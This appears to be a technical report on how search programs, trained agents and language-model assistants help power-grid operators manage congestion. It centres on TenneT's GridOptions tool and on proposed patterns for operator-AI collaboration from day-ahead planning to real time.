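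In the TenneT incident, the urgency at 120% favoured giving the problem to the AI, but nobody knew the cause, which favoured the operator. A rule that assigned the entire problem to one of them would have to decide whether urgency or ambiguity mattered more. It might work better to split the roles, with software searching for switching options while the operator looked for the missing 70 MW. The capability scores might also mislead, because an AI could have an excellent record on days when the forecast was right and still be a poor choice when it was wrong.

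Any change of control during a shift can also surprise the operator. Suppose an AI is managing one substation while the operator deals with congestion elsewhere. The flows then move outside the range the AI can handle, and it hands the substation back. The operator may miss the message, or may need several minutes to work out what the AI has already switched. An AI takeover can be just as confusing if the operator is halfway through a switching sequence. A clear message helps, but if a heavy workload triggered the change, the operator will have little time to read it.

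The National Academies call for research on when such transitions should happen, who should start them and how to avoid interruptions and sudden peaks in workload. One possible compromise is to have the operator authorise a change in advance. For example, the operator could allow the AI to take over monitoring of a quiet region whenever an overload occurs elsewhere. The main display could show when the AI had done so.

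Mussi and colleagues go further, suggesting that an assistant could use physiological data to estimate an operator's stress and mental performance, then adjust the information and tasks to suit, without the operator explicitly perceiving it. This could make the assistant less work to manage. But it fits badly with AI4REALNET's own requirement that the operator and the AI both know who is doing what, because operators can't allow for a change they haven't been shown.

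### Teammate or tool?

Researchers also disagree about whether an AI can belong to a team. The psychologist Eduardo Salas and his colleagues defined a team in 1992 as two or more people who interact dynamically, interdependently and adaptively towards a common goal. Researchers who apply the term to AI put most weight on interdependence. The National Academies, for instance, count an experiment as research on team performance if the people and automation in it depended on each other to reach common goals.

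In congestion management, the operator and the AI can each have something the other needs. A search program can test far more switching plans than an operator, but it may have no record that a crew has just arrived at a substation. A one-way list of recommendations would leave some of this information out. Koster therefore argues that collaboration requires two-way communication and a common understanding of the situation, as well as work on the same task. Hoc and colleagues similarly trace many of the psychological problems of in-car automation to poor communication between driver and machine.

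Hoc defines cooperation broadly. Two agents cooperate if their activities may interfere and at least one of them tries to manage the interference to benefit its own work or a common task. By this definition, an operator who works around the limits of a rigid program is already cooperating with it. So even if operators and software depend on each other, that does not prove that designers should build the software as a teammate.

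The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is a leading advocate of treating AI as a powerful tool under human control rather than as a teammate. One of his reasons is that software, unlike a colleague, can't answer for a mistake. Another is that the idea of a teammate encourages designers to imitate people, when computers are useful largely because they work differently. Shneiderman also rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. Contingency studies illustrate his point, since they automate an enormous amount of calculation and give operators more control over the grid.

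Some supporters of closer collaboration accept part of this criticism. Critics have asked whether it makes sense to call AI trustworthy when it has no motives or moral obligations. AI4REALNET's members respond by defining trustworthiness as compliance with specific ethical requirements and dropping the comparison with trust between people. Marot and colleagues describe their proposed grid assistant as an artificial agent, but one that helps with a limited set of tasks, leaves the operator in control and builds the operator's skills.

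Supporters of either view can also agree that operators need something worthwhile to do. A design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires that users have an active role at every level of automation, because passive users can't stay aware of a system's state. Mussi and colleagues suggest making the operator a "director" who instructs AI agents, which then divide the subtasks among themselves. Lew and colleagues disagree in the case of small nuclear reactors that have proved able to run almost unattended. They consider it superficial to station people in a control room where they have nothing to do 99.9% of the time, and would judge the system by its performance instead of the operators' situation awareness. That argument does not suit TenneT's control room, where operators intervene much more often.

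The choice between a teammate and a tool would affect how the software behaves when an operator rejects its advice. Suppose an AI repeatedly proposes opening a certain coupler, and the operator refuses each time because a crew is working nearby. An AI built as a teammate might ask why, or learn from the refusals and stop proposing it. If it drew the wrong conclusion from them, it might keep leaving the coupler out after the crew had gone, and the operator might not realise that an option was missing. With a tool, the operator would exclude the coupler until a set time, such as 15:00, and the exclusion would stay visible on the screen until it expired. This is more predictable, but it takes the operator a few moments and depends on somebody remembering to enter the exclusion.

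The two approaches would also handle the mismatch between 0 and 70 MW differently. A teammate might connect it with the rising overload and ask the operator whether the plant was the cause. A tool might raise an alarm under a rule the TSO had set in advance, or show the mismatch when the operator opened the right display. The teammate could catch problems for which nobody had written a rule, but it would interrupt more often and ask some irrelevant questions. In both cases the operator could keep authority over what to do about the plant, so a TSO can choose how much initiative to allow its software without first deciding whether to call it a teammate.

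## How AI tools produce advice for operators

Software can produce advice on congestion in at least three ways. A search program calculates the effects of many switching plans and keeps the good ones. A trained agent proposes actions that tended to work during its training on a simulated grid. A language-model assistant takes questions and answers them in ordinary language, preferably after running a calculation. The method determines what operators can change and what kind of mistake to expect. TenneT has deployed a search program, GridOptions. The trained agents described below are prototypes tested in simulation, and language-model assistants are the least proven of the three.

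### How GridOptions finds its plans

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of GridOptions, which covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110 kV grid. Cheap land there has attracted solar parks, and power flows no longer follow the patterns operators are used to. The tool takes a model of the grid and a forecast of the next day's production and consumption. It returns a set of plans, each giving the grid's configuration for every hour.

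A good plan has to do well on five objectives:

- low N-0 loading
- low N-1 loading
- few moments in the day when somebody has to switch
- few open couplers
- small changes from one configuration to the next.

The first two protect the grid, and the other three keep the plan simple. These aims often conflict, since the plan with the lowest loading may also need the most switching.

The search begins with load-flow calculations, which work out the power on every line from how much producers feed in, how much consumers draw, and how the lines connect. GridOptions first uses the DC approximation, which assumes normal voltages and no losses. This is less accurate than a full AC calculation but so much faster that the program can calculate the line loadings for every permitted configuration in every hour. A permitted configuration has at most three open couplers, and no single failure can cut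 off part of the grid.

There are still too many of these results to combine into plans, so the program narrows them down with a step that Viebahn and colleagues named Tetris selection. For each hour, it drops the configurations that exceed the grid's limits. It then picks those that stay within the limits for the longest unbroken period, until every hour has enough of them. A configuration that works from 08:00 to 18:00 is more useful to an operator than one that works only at noon, because it needs less switching.

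The program then joins configurations into plans. It builds a graph in which each point is one configuration in one hour, and each step from one point to the next has a penalty, which is a weighted sum of the objectives. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard route-finding method, finds the path through the day with the lowest total penalty. Nobody can say in advance how much extra loading one switching action is worth, so the program repeats the calculation with many random sets of weights. The resulting plan hardly changes the configuration during the day if nearly all the weight is on switching, but may change it several times if the weight is on loading.

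Finally, GridOptions sorts the plans into groups according to the substations they use. From each group it keeps the best plan for each objective, the best on average and a few with the least switching. This usually leaves 20 to 30 plans for a day. PowerFactory, the power-system simulator that TenneT already uses in its operations, checks the plans with full AC calculations. The operator sees them in a table with loadings for every hour. Researchers call this kind of search multi-objective quality-diversity optimisation, because it looks for plans that are good in several respects and differ from one another.

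### Why a tool might keep a worse plan

The following invented example shows what diverse plans add. All the plans cover the same afternoon. A switching step is a moment when the grid's configuration changes.

| Plan | Highest N-1 loading | Switching steps | Substations used |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 104% | 1 | North |
| B | 96% | 3 | North and East |
| C | 97% | 4 | South |

One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because it has a lower loading and fewer steps. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A needs less switching but leaves an overload. The undominated plans form the Pareto front, and a program that kept only this front would discard C.

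A diversity method may keep C because C works differently from the other plans. GridOptions would keep it as the best plan in its own group. If a crew is at the East substation that afternoon, the operator can't use B, and C is the only one of the three plans that avoids an overload. However, keeping such plans makes the list longer, and some of them will look pointless until an operator notices which substations they use.

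Using random weights can also miss plans that no other plan dominates. Suppose a fourth plan, D, has a loading of 101% and two steps, so that none of the others dominates it. Going from A to D takes one extra step and lowers the loading by 3 points. Going from D to B takes one more step and lowers it by 5 points. Any weighting that makes the first change worthwhile also makes the second worthwhile, so D never ranks first, however many weights the program tries. GridOptions partly avoids this problem by keeping several of the best plans for each set of weights.

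A conventional recommendation system would probably show the operator only plan B, to accept or reject. In 2023 Tim Miller proposed an alternative called Evaluative AI, in which the software gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the person to weigh it. Plan B's loading of 96% would count in its favour, and its three steps and reliance on East would count against it. Plan A would have the advantage of needing only one step and the disadvantage of leaving an overload. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool for Power Grid Congestion* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) regards GridOptions as a form of Evaluative AI and argues that this approach uses operators' expertise and makes them less likely either to follow the software blindly or to ignore it.

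The argument is plausible, since an operator who sees why B is good can also see when it stops being good. But GridOptions offers evidence only about the plans on its own list. An operator with a different idea has to test it elsewhere, as the operator in the TenneT incident did by running a contingency study on two rerouting ideas. An ordinary contingency study can test an operator's idea but does not suggest any.

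### GridOptions in the control room

The published results are encouraging but limited. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. In one example, switching at two substations in the morning removed the overloads in all but one hour. If the 10 to 20% is a relative reduction, a line loaded to 115% would drop to between 92% and 103.5%, so some lines would still need another measure. The paper also says the tool's plans did better than those operators usually considered, but it does not show that comparison and leaves a detailed analysis of many congested days to a separate article.

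In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans instead of running a full search every day. A daily search would have taken too long, and operators would have had to study a new set of unfamiliar plans each evening before they could trust them. The search ran separately on past days, and developers revised the list perhaps once a month after going through new plans with the operators. Each evening, the software only calculated how the listed plans would perform under the next day's forecast.

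The shortlist makes the advice easier to understand, and an operator who has used a plan before knows what it involves. But the tool can miss a suitable plan on unusual days, when operators most need new ideas. A shortlisted plan can also leave an overload, as plan A does above, because developers selected it for other days.

TenneT's eight senior operators were using GridOptions at the time of the 2025 evaluation, and a paper by Koster and colleagues, published in April 2026, describes it as a deployed tool that still gives one-way advice. NESO, which runs Great Britain's electricity system, found partly developed tools for optimising grid topology in operation at 13 TSOs in Europe, Asia and the United States, with evidence of savings of up to $100 million. According to NESO, in most cases a support team has to run the simulations and then advise the operators. The team can explain the advice,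 but this extra step adds a delay.

Papers on GridOptions describe its timeframe differently. The original paper uses "day-ahead" in its title and "day-ahead/intraday" in its text. The 2025 evaluation calls the tool intraday, meaning that it looks up to 24 hours ahead. Operators use it in the evening to analyse the next day, as part of a security check that TenneT classes as intraday. If intraday means later the same day, GridOptions is a day-ahead tool. Its developers mention using it closer to real time as a possible extension.

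Operators can change very little inside GridOptions. They choose the day and the version of the forecast. After that, they can only sort and filter the plans and choose what to view, such as the full N-1 results for one plan or a drawing of the switches at one substation. They can't tell the tool that a coupler is out of use, or fix the configuration of one substation and ask for the best plan around it. Koster and colleagues propose an interface that would allow this, but so far it is only a design. For now, operators can only choose among the plans or use none of them.

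The tool relies on the forecast, so an undeclared plant like the one in the TenneT incident will make its advice unreliable. It considers only substation switching, so it can't find a plan that combines one switching step with a small redispatch. The search ignores voltage limits and the grid's stability in the seconds after a fault. Because the AC check comes last, the tool may already have dropped a good plan based on the less accurate DC figures.

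### What a search can miss

An operator who sees 20 plans cannot tell whether a better one exists. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem by finding every best trade-off for one badly congested day on part of the Dutch grid. With all couplers closed, the normal configuration, N-1 loading was at least 100% in every hour and peaked at 144%.

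The method used four objectives: the highest N-1 loading, the largest number of open couplers, the number of configuration changes and the hours spent away from the normal configuration. Between about 19,600 and 39,200 configurations were available in each hour, too many to check every possible sequence. But a plan that operators would accept changes only a few times a day, so the method divides the day into blocks during which the configuration stays the same. There are 44,552 ways to divide 24 hours into blocks with at most five changes. The method reserves some blocks for the normal configuration. For each of the others, it has to consider only the configuration with the lowest peak loading among those with a permitted number of open couplers. With the load flows already calculated, this took less than three minutes.

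The result was 83 trade-offs, which about 164 million plans could achieve. One of them brought the highest loading down to about 80%, but it needed three open couplers and five changes. A single change could also avoid the overload, but every plan that avoided the overload kept the grid out of its normal configuration all day. An operator who likes to return to normal as soon as possible would want to know this before drawing up a plan.

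Groeneveld and colleagues then ran an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with a population of plans, combines and alters them, and keeps the better ones. Within its 30-minute limit, the best version found nine of the 83 trade-offs but no plan without an overload. An operator who relied on it would probably have concluded that switching could not solve the problem and paid for redispatch. Nothing on the screen would have indicated a failure, because the nine plans were all good.

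This study does not show that GridOptions makes the same mistake, because GridOptions uses a different search method and Groeneveld and colleagues did not compare the two. They also studied only one day, used DC calculations and treated forecasts as certain. Their method finds the best plans only for the objectives it can handle. TenneT would like it to minimise the number of busbar operations between one configuration and the next, but it can't do this yet. A plan with a single change of configuration may therefore require work at several couplers at once.

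Other researchers are trying to make searches fast enough for larger grids and shorter deadlines. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) tests a prototype on real data from two European TSOs, with a target of producing a result in less than 15 minutes. MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity method that sorts solutions into cells by how they work and keeps the best in each cell, so plan C in the example above could be kept in its own cell. One TSO rejects any plan that makes the consequences of a busbar failure worse, while the other's grid has so far been evaluated without busbar failures. The same program could therefore approve a plan for one TSO that it would reject for the other. People set these safety criteria, and operators need to know what they are.

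TenneT has also sped up its ordinary security calculations. LF Energy's *Grid Security at Scale* (2026) reports that a new platform called ReFlow runs them ten times faster, in seconds instead of minutes. LF Energy is an open-source foundation and ReFlow runs on its software, so the report is partly an advertisement. But a gain of this size would make it more practical to repeat a search whenever the forecast changed, instead of once in the evening.

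### Agents trained on simulated grids

A trained agent does much of its calculation in advance, while a search program starts afresh for each problem. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts in a simulation, receives a score and gradually learns to choose actions that lead to higher scores. Letting it practise on a real grid would be unacceptable, so RTE developed a simulator called Grid2Op and started a competition, Learning to Run a Power Network. In the 2022 edition, agents had to keep a simulated grid with 118 substations and 186 lines from collapsing. Every five simulated minutes, an agent could switch lines or busbars, change the output of producers and use storage. Overloaded lines could disconnect automatically.

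The Viennese company enliteAI won that edition with an agent based on AlphaZero, a method first used to master chess and Go. The agent's neural network suggests promising actions, and a tree search simulates what might follow from each. During training, the network learns from the search results, so its suggestions improve. A separate optimiser handles redispatch.

*Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) compares several ways of running a simulated grid. The grid kept running for about 19% of the time steps with no intervention and 74.5% with redispatch alone. Without redispatch, a program that tried every topological action and took the best at each step reached 61%, while the trained network without a tree search reached 50%. Combining the trained agent with redispatch kept the grid running for 82% of the time steps and reduced redispatch costs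 by 60%. No transmission system operator could accept failure in the remaining 18%, but the tests came from a competition that included simulated attacks and was much harsher than an ordinary week.

In the same study, the agent's top-ranked topological action was the best one to combine with redispatch in only 65% of cases. The combined agent therefore keeps its five best topological actions and calculates a suitable redispatch for each. Similarly, the first item on a ranked list may not be an operator's best choice if they intend to add another measure.

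*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* describes how the company turned its agent into an adviser in 2023. One part of the software monitors the grid continuously. When it finds that a line is likely to exceed its limit, the agent searches for single actions or sequences of actions that would relieve the line. It then gives the operator a ranked list, with the simulated effect of each action and an N-1 check of the resulting grid. The operator can test an action in a load-flow simulation before confirming it, and the software then applies it. The list appears in less than three seconds, which leaves most of the available time for the operator's own checks. This work was done on the simulated grid, and the company says the tool is still a long way from use in a real control room.

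When planning the next day, the operator can also set a preference between switching and redispatch, from 0 (redispatch only) to 1 (switching only). The company tested five settings on 246 simulated days with congestion. In the table, remaining congestion is a share of what would have occurred without action, and the other two columns are shares of the highest value among the five settings.

| Preference | Remaining congestion | Switching | Redispatch |
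|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (redispatch only) | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 0.48% | 3% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0.39% | 57% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 0.37% | 85% | 3% |
| 1 (switching only) | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

All three mixed settings left less congestion than either extreme. However, equal movements of the control can have very unequal effects. Moving it from 0.25 to 0.5 produces about twenty times as much switching and cuts redispatch to roughly a fifth of its previous level, which would surprise an operator who expected a small change. Showing plans for several settings side by side would be safer, and the software can also do this.

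The same paper tests what happens when the forecast is wrong. The researchers made plans that used only switching, then tested them in four cases where wind power differed from the forecast. In two cases, all wind farms produced 10% more or 10% less than forecast. In the other two, wind power rose by 25% in one half of the grid and fell by 25% in the other. More than three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made the overload much worse, sometimes disastrously. An average would hide these cases, so the software should test each proposed action against several possible forecasts and warn the operator about the fragile ones. The researchers were considering adding this check to their assistant.

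A trained agent is also limited by its training, which rewarded it for reducing overloads on a particular simulated grid. Nothing in that training steers it away from a substation where a crew is working, so somebody has to add a rule or the operator has to reject the action. The agent may also perform worse in situations that were rare in training, and the operator can't see this from the ranking alone. A search program shares these weaknesses only in part. The load-flow simulation can confirm that an action works under the forecast, but not whether the agent overlooked a better one.

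### Newer agents from 2025 and 2026

Since then, much of the European work has moved to AI4REALNET. The project's report for the year to September 2025, CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, says that an agent trained to imitate examples of good decisions did better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. The report gives no figures, so readers cannot judge how large the improvement was or whether an operator would notice it.

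Imitation could also combine searches and agents. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest training an agent on the output of their exact method, so that it could propose similar plans in near real time without repeating all the load-flow calculations. Nobody has tested this yet. The agent would learn from much better examples than an evolutionary search provides, but it would also have the same limits as those examples, including the DC approximation.

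The project's software is available as AINETUS, an open-source collection that includes trained agents, an operator interface, a neural network that estimates power flows, and functions that predict when an agent is likely to fail. Bessa (2026) reported in *AINETUS*, a February presentation to LF Energy, that the partners had developed and tested the components within the project and planned to integrate them at RTE in April. This integration would test whether the components work together, and using them on a live grid would be a much later step.

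LF Energy's *AINETUS* page lists the collection at the "sandbox" stage and says it currently focuses on real-time support, with switching and redispatch for congestion. The page says each recommendation will come with an explanation and an estimate of uncertainty. These would address the main weakness of the 2023 assistant, but the page reports no test of whether the estimates are accurate. A 90% confidence estimate helps an operator only if such advice is right about nine times in ten, including on days when the forecast is poor.

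The developers of the neural network for power flows build the conservation of power into its training, which should make its estimates more realistic than those of a network trained on data alone. The network could allow an agent to examine many more actions in the same time. But its results are still estimates, so an operator would want to check the chosen action with a conventional calculation before anyone opens a coupler. GridOptions already searches with a rough method and then checks the shortlist with an accurate one.

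### Assistants built on language models

A language model can write a convincing sentence about a power line's loading without calculating anything, so developers connect it to software that can calculate. For example, GridMind, a research system from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, calls power-flow solvers.

Suppose an operator asks an AI assistant, "What happens if we open the coupler at South at 14:00?" The assistant's language model first has to identify the study needed, in this case an N-1 contingency study. It then fills in the coupler, the time and the forecast to use as inputs. The solver runs the study and returns a table of loadings, which the model summarises in words. If the operator asks a follow-up question, such as whether opening the coupler an hour later would be better, the assistant repeats the process.

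The solver's numbers are as reliable as those of any other contingency study with the same inputs, but the language model can make mistakes before and after the solver runs. If South has two couplers and the model picks the wrong one, the solver returns correct results for the wrong coupler. In the summary, the model might write 97% where the table has 107%, or mention the worst overload and leave out the second. It might also skip the solver and answer from patterns in its training text.

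A fluent wrong answer from a model looks exactly like a correct one, with a number, a reason and a confident tone. A failed calculation is easier to recognize. An AC solver adjusts its voltage estimates until the power flowing in and out of every point balances, and if it finds no solution, it reports that it has not converged. Conventional software can also be wrong without warning. A study that used 0 MW for the plant in the TenneT incident would have converged on the wrong flows. But the operator could find that input on a screen and correct it, whereas a model's misreading of a question may leave no trace unless the software displays how the model interpreted it.

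Developers can reduce this risk fairly simply. The assistant could show the exact study it ran, including the coupler's name and the time, next to the solver's table. Another program could check that every number in the summary appears in the table and that no overload is missing. If the solver had not run, the assistant could refuse to give any loadings. The language model would then serve as an interface to the solver, and operators in a hurry could ignore its prose.

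Tests should measure the accuracy of each step separately. If a model chose the right study with the right inputs 95% of the time and summarised the results correctly 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, about 90% of its answers would be right at both steps. Tests should also distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones, since leaving out an overload matters much more than writing a clumsy sentence. Some of the test questions should be vague, because operators under pressure will not always give the full name of a substation.

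Developers' descriptions of their products can't replace testing. NLR's *Co-Simulation Meets AI* (2025), a presentation from a US national energy laboratory, introduced eGridGPT, a language model designed to run on computers at the control room's site. The abstract says the talk would demonstrate that the model can improve estimates of the grid's current state, forecasts of variable energy sources and the efficiency of operations, but it gives no error rates. Running the model on site can help keep sensitive grid data inside the company, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate.

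Language models may be most useful at first for tasks whose answers the operator can check at a glance, such as finding the right paragraph of a switching procedure. They could also let operators guide a search program that lacks the necessary controls. An operator might type "leave East alone until 15:00", and the model would turn this into a constraint for the next search. This would be quicker than filling in a form, but the screen would need to show "East: no switching before 15:00" for the operator to confirm before the search began.

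## How roles change from day-ahead planning to real time

An operator preparing tomorrow's plan can easily tell the software to leave the East substation alone until 15:00. After a line has tripped, the same operator may have only minutes to find a remedy and no time to discuss it. Koster and colleagues therefore propose three patterns of collaboration, one for each timeframe. TenneT's experts helped write the patterns and thought them achievable, but the patterns are still designs, and nobody has shown that they improve grid operations.

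### Why one form of interaction is not enough

During two think-aloud sessions in TenneT's control room, operators' decisions depended strongly on how much time they had and how predictable the grid was. Koster and colleagues conclude that forecast uncertainty falls and time pressure rises as real time approaches, but they present this as a general relationship and do not measure either one.

The following invented figures show an operator's view of one line, which may be overloaded at 16:00.

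| Time of the forecast | Predicted N-1 loading at 16:00 | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 16:00 the day before | 85 to 125% | 24 hours |
| 10:00 | 98 to 116% | 6 hours |
| 15:45 | 108 to 110% | 15 minutes |

The day before, the operator doesn't know whether there will be an overload. A detailed plan might deal with conditions that never occur, but there is plenty of time to examine several possibilities. Software that quickly returned a single plan would be unsuitable at this stage because it would make the forecast seem more certain than it is. At 15:45 the operator knows the size of the problem, but a producer that needs three hours to start can no longer help, and software that spends an hour comparing scenarios would be useless.

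The relationship applies to forecast uncertainty, but operators also face other kinds. In the TenneT incident, the operator could read the loading from a live display but did not know its cause until much later. Forecast uncertainty falls in steps, with each new forecast. Time pressure depends partly on the remedy. If the operator needs the slow producer by 16:00, the decision is already urgent at 13:00. Koster accepts that the boundaries between timeframes are not fixed and that a congestion event moves gradually from one to the next.

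The table summarises the three patterns.

| | Day-ahead | Intraday | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast uncertainty | High | Medium | Low |
| Goal | Families of plans for different scenarios | A set of staggered plans | One plan |
| Operator's tasks | Identify patterns and trends in the congestion | Set priorities; develop, evaluate and carry out plans | Limit and guide the search; carry out the plan |
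| AI's tasks | Optimise for several possible forecasts | Optimise around the parts the operator has fixed | Optimise fast |
| Main level of abstraction | Goals and frames | Values and trade-offs | Implementation |
| Style | Exploring | Refining repeatedly | Converging fast |

### Day-ahead: exploring without committing

In the day-ahead pattern, the AI first shows the operator four forecasts, all with congestion. The operator sees that the location and severity of the congestion vary between forecasts and attributes the differences to the weather. In the Joint Control Framework, this judgement is at the level of frames, because the operator is working out what kind of problem it is.

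The operator then selects two forecasts that differ in important ways and asks the AI to optimise the grid for each. The searches produce different plans, so the operator tells the AI to test each forecast's plans against the other forecast to find one that works for both. Koster and colleagues give no figures for this cross-test, so the example below uses invented ones. The percentages are the highest N-1 loading that would remain under each plan, and the limit is 100%.

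| Plan | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 112% |
| Y | 108% | 96% |
| Z | 99% | 99% |

X is the best plan under forecast 1 and Y is the best under forecast 2, but each leaves an overload if the other forecast comes true. Only Z keeps the grid within its limits under both, although it isn't the best plan under either. The operator is looking for the plan with the lowest worst case:

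*worst case = the higher of the loadings under forecast 1 and forecast 2*

This is 112% for X, 108% for Y and 99% for Z.

The cross-test can find Z only if Z is among the plans tested. A program that returned just the best plan for each forecast would offer X and Y, and the operator might conclude that no plan covers both cases. GridOptions keeps a longer and more varied list, which would be more likely to include Z.

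Average loading can also be misleading. If forecast 1 had an 80% chance of being right, the average loading under X would be 98.4%, slightly lower than under Z, but X would still leave an overload one time in five. Koster and colleagues call the AI's day-ahead task "probabilistic optimisation", but the steps they list include no probabilities. The AI runs a search for each forecast the operator selects. To decide whether preventing an unlikely overload is worth the cost, the operator would also need to know how likely each forecast is.

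Z has weaknesses too, because a small forecast error could use up its margin of one percentage point and nobody has tested it under the other two forecasts. In the published sequence, the operator finds that a plan covering both scenarios needs several consecutive actions to be more effective. They fix part of the configuration and run another search. Even with a robust plan, the operator then chooses to wait and monitor how well it performs as the forecasts change. In the example, an operator who waited could switch to X if forecast 1 became nearly certain, and gain a margin of 5 points.

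It is unclear whether all this work is worthwhile a day ahead. Koster warns that robust plans made this early can be wasteful because the situation will probably change, yet the day-ahead sequence ends with such a plan. A busy operator could reasonably stop after the cross-test, keep X, Y and Z, and return to them when the forecast improves.

### Intraday: refining a staggered plan

In the intraday pattern, the operator expects congestion but doesn't know exactly how severe it will be. The goal is a staggered plan, with a first action for milder cases and further actions ready if the congestion gets worse. Koster describes these actions as ranging from light adjustments to more invasive switching.

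The AI first shows the expected congestion. The operator reviews the plans from an ordinary N-1 search, notices that most of the effective ones use the same configuration at one substation, and fixes that configuration. The operator then asks the AI to find the best configuration for a second substation, and the AI returns results and a recommendation. Some congestion remains, so the operator fixes both configurations and requests another search to cover the uncertainty. After reviewing the results for two scenarios, the operator adopts a set of staggered plans. The AI then repeats its studies as new forecasts arrive and alerts the operator if the congestion exceeds what the plans can handle.

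In a hypothetical example, opening a coupler at the North substation lowers a line's N-1 loading by 10 percentage points, and opening one at the East substation lowers it by another 8.

| Forecast loading without action | Operator's action | Loading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100% | None | Up to 100% |
| 100 to 110% | Open the coupler at North | 90 to 100% |
| 110 to 118% | Open the couplers at North and East | 92 to 100% |
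| Above 118% | Look for another remedy | Above 100% without one |

If the forecast rises from 107% to 113% at 14:00, the operator already knows that East is the next step. Otherwise, nobody has to operate the switch there. The effects of two couplers rarely add up this neatly in a real grid, so software would need to calculate each combination separately.

Fixing part of the plan makes the next search smaller. With ten couplers, fixing four cuts the number of configurations from 1,024 to 64. The operator may also understand the result better because they chose part of it.

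However, fixing one substation at a time can miss a better combination. Suppose the best setting at North brings the loading down to 104%, and the best setting at East then lowers it to 99%. A different setting at North might reach only 106% alone but 95% together with another setting at East. An operator who first fixed North at its best setting would miss the second combination. One precaution would be a final search in which the AI could change both substations again. This would take longer, but operators usually have time for it several hours ahead.

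In this timeframe, most of the operator's reasoning involves value judgments, such as how much extra switching a lower loading is worth. Koster believes collaboration between operators and AI is most powerful here, when the forecast is accurate enough to act on and there is still time to revise a plan. That is plausible, but nobody has compared how well collaboration works in practice across the three timeframes.

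### Real time: converging on one plan

The real-time pattern deals with an unplanned outage. The AI detects that a component has failed and the grid is now seriously outside its security limits, and it warns the operator to act urgently. The operator looks at the existing plans, which come from an N-1 calculation, and decides to check them quickly for N-2 security using the latest data. N-2 refers to the loss of two components, and since one has already failed, the operator is checking whether the grid could survive another failure.

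The operator limits the search to one region and less than five minutes of computing time. The AI runs the search and shows the results with their trade-offs, and the operator chooses a plan that relieves the congestion under N-2 conditions. The published sequence ends with this choice, but the operator is also responsible for carrying out the plan.

Restricting the region leaves fewer configurations to search but may exclude a useful coupler just outside it. A time limit stops the search before it has finished, so the best plan found by then may be poor. In the Dutch test, the evolutionary algorithm missed every plan that avoided an overload, so an operator who gets no good result after five minutes can't conclude that switching won't help.

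Operators also need time for their own work. If an overload must end within 15 minutes and the switching takes five, a tool that searches for five minutes leaves operators five minutes to set the limits, compare the results and check that nobody is working near the switches. Faster tools, such as the trained agents tested on simulated grids, could leave them more time.

Koster and colleagues describe real-time work as low in abstraction, because experienced operators can move quickly from recognising a problem to acting on it. But four of the operator's seven steps are at the level of values, where they judge urgency and compare results. The more important difference is that the operator never has to move above that level to reconsider the goal or the nature of the problem. This makes sense when a component has failed and everybody knows which one. But the real-time pattern has no step for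 asking what the forecast left out, which the operator had to do in the TenneT incident.

The design is also unclear about how much choice the operator gets. In their explanation, Koster and colleagues say the search produces a single plan to act on, but in their list of steps the AI presents several options with trade-offs.

### Sharing initiative without sharing authority

The AI starts the exchange in all three patterns, either by reporting an outage or by showing that congestion is likely. The operator then redirects it by choosing forecasts, fixing substations or limiting a search. Both can take the initiative, but only the operator has authority. In the three published sequences, the AI perceives, calculates, presents and suggests, while the operator has all 11 decision points. The Joint Control Framework does allow software to have decision points.

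In day-ahead planning, the AI that Koster describes only presents results. Its only two suggestions are that an outage needs urgent action and that the operator should choose a particular intraday plan. Koster acknowledges that this AI is a preprogrammed optimisation algorithm rather than an autonomous teammate, and that the operator sets the goal and makes the final decision.

The AI can influence the operator's decisions even without a decision point of its own. Its four day-ahead forecasts may leave out the weather that occurs. After the operator adopts an intraday plan, the software monitors it, and the operator may not look at the plan again until an alert arrives.

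The AI also contributes least to the most abstract reasoning. After the first step of the day-ahead pattern, it works only at the level of implementation, calculating and presenting the results of specific configurations. The operator has to work out why the forecasts differ and what to aim for. Koster suggests that a future AI could recognise recurring patterns and offer its own hypotheses, but keeps the present designs simpler to stay close to real control room practice.

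### The interface prototype

Koster and colleagues combine the three patterns in a mock-up interface based on GridOptions, meant to show how operators might use such a tool. Its timeline runs from real time to 48 hours ahead, so a congestion event moves along it as its start approaches.

Under this timeline, the top panel shows the congestion expected if nobody changes the grid. Red marks periods with congested lines or transformers, and yellow marks periods with nearly congested ones. The operator can choose between forecast sources and view earlier versions of a forecast. If the predicted loading for 16:00 has risen with every update, the operator may want to prepare for a higher loading than the latest forecast shows.

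The middle panel holds strategies that the operator has pinned and shows their effect on the predicted congestion. The operator can open a staggered plan to inspect each layer or reduce it to a few indicators. In Koster's example, two plans solve a problem at first, but one stops working as the congestion develops. An operator who had pinned both would already have a replacement.

At the bottom, an iteration manager tracks the searches. Blue bars show baseline searches, and grey bars show searches the operator has built on those baselines by adding constraints. Several searches can run for the same period, for example to explore different scenarios.

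Koster's thesis also includes a panel where the operator can request a search by selecting substations or overloaded lines, a starting configuration, a timeframe and a maximum running time. Before starting it, the operator can see how long the search will probably take and how much computing power is available. The real-time pattern depends on controls like these, which GridOptions does not yet have.

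#### What the experts thought

Koster presented the design as a storyboard in two 60-minute online sessions, one with a TenneT researcher who is an expert on control rooms and one with the lead engineer of the optimisation tool. Both welcomed the ability to follow plans over time. The engineer compared it to Buienradar, a Dutch rain radar service, where people move through a series of images and judge for themselves where the rain is heading.

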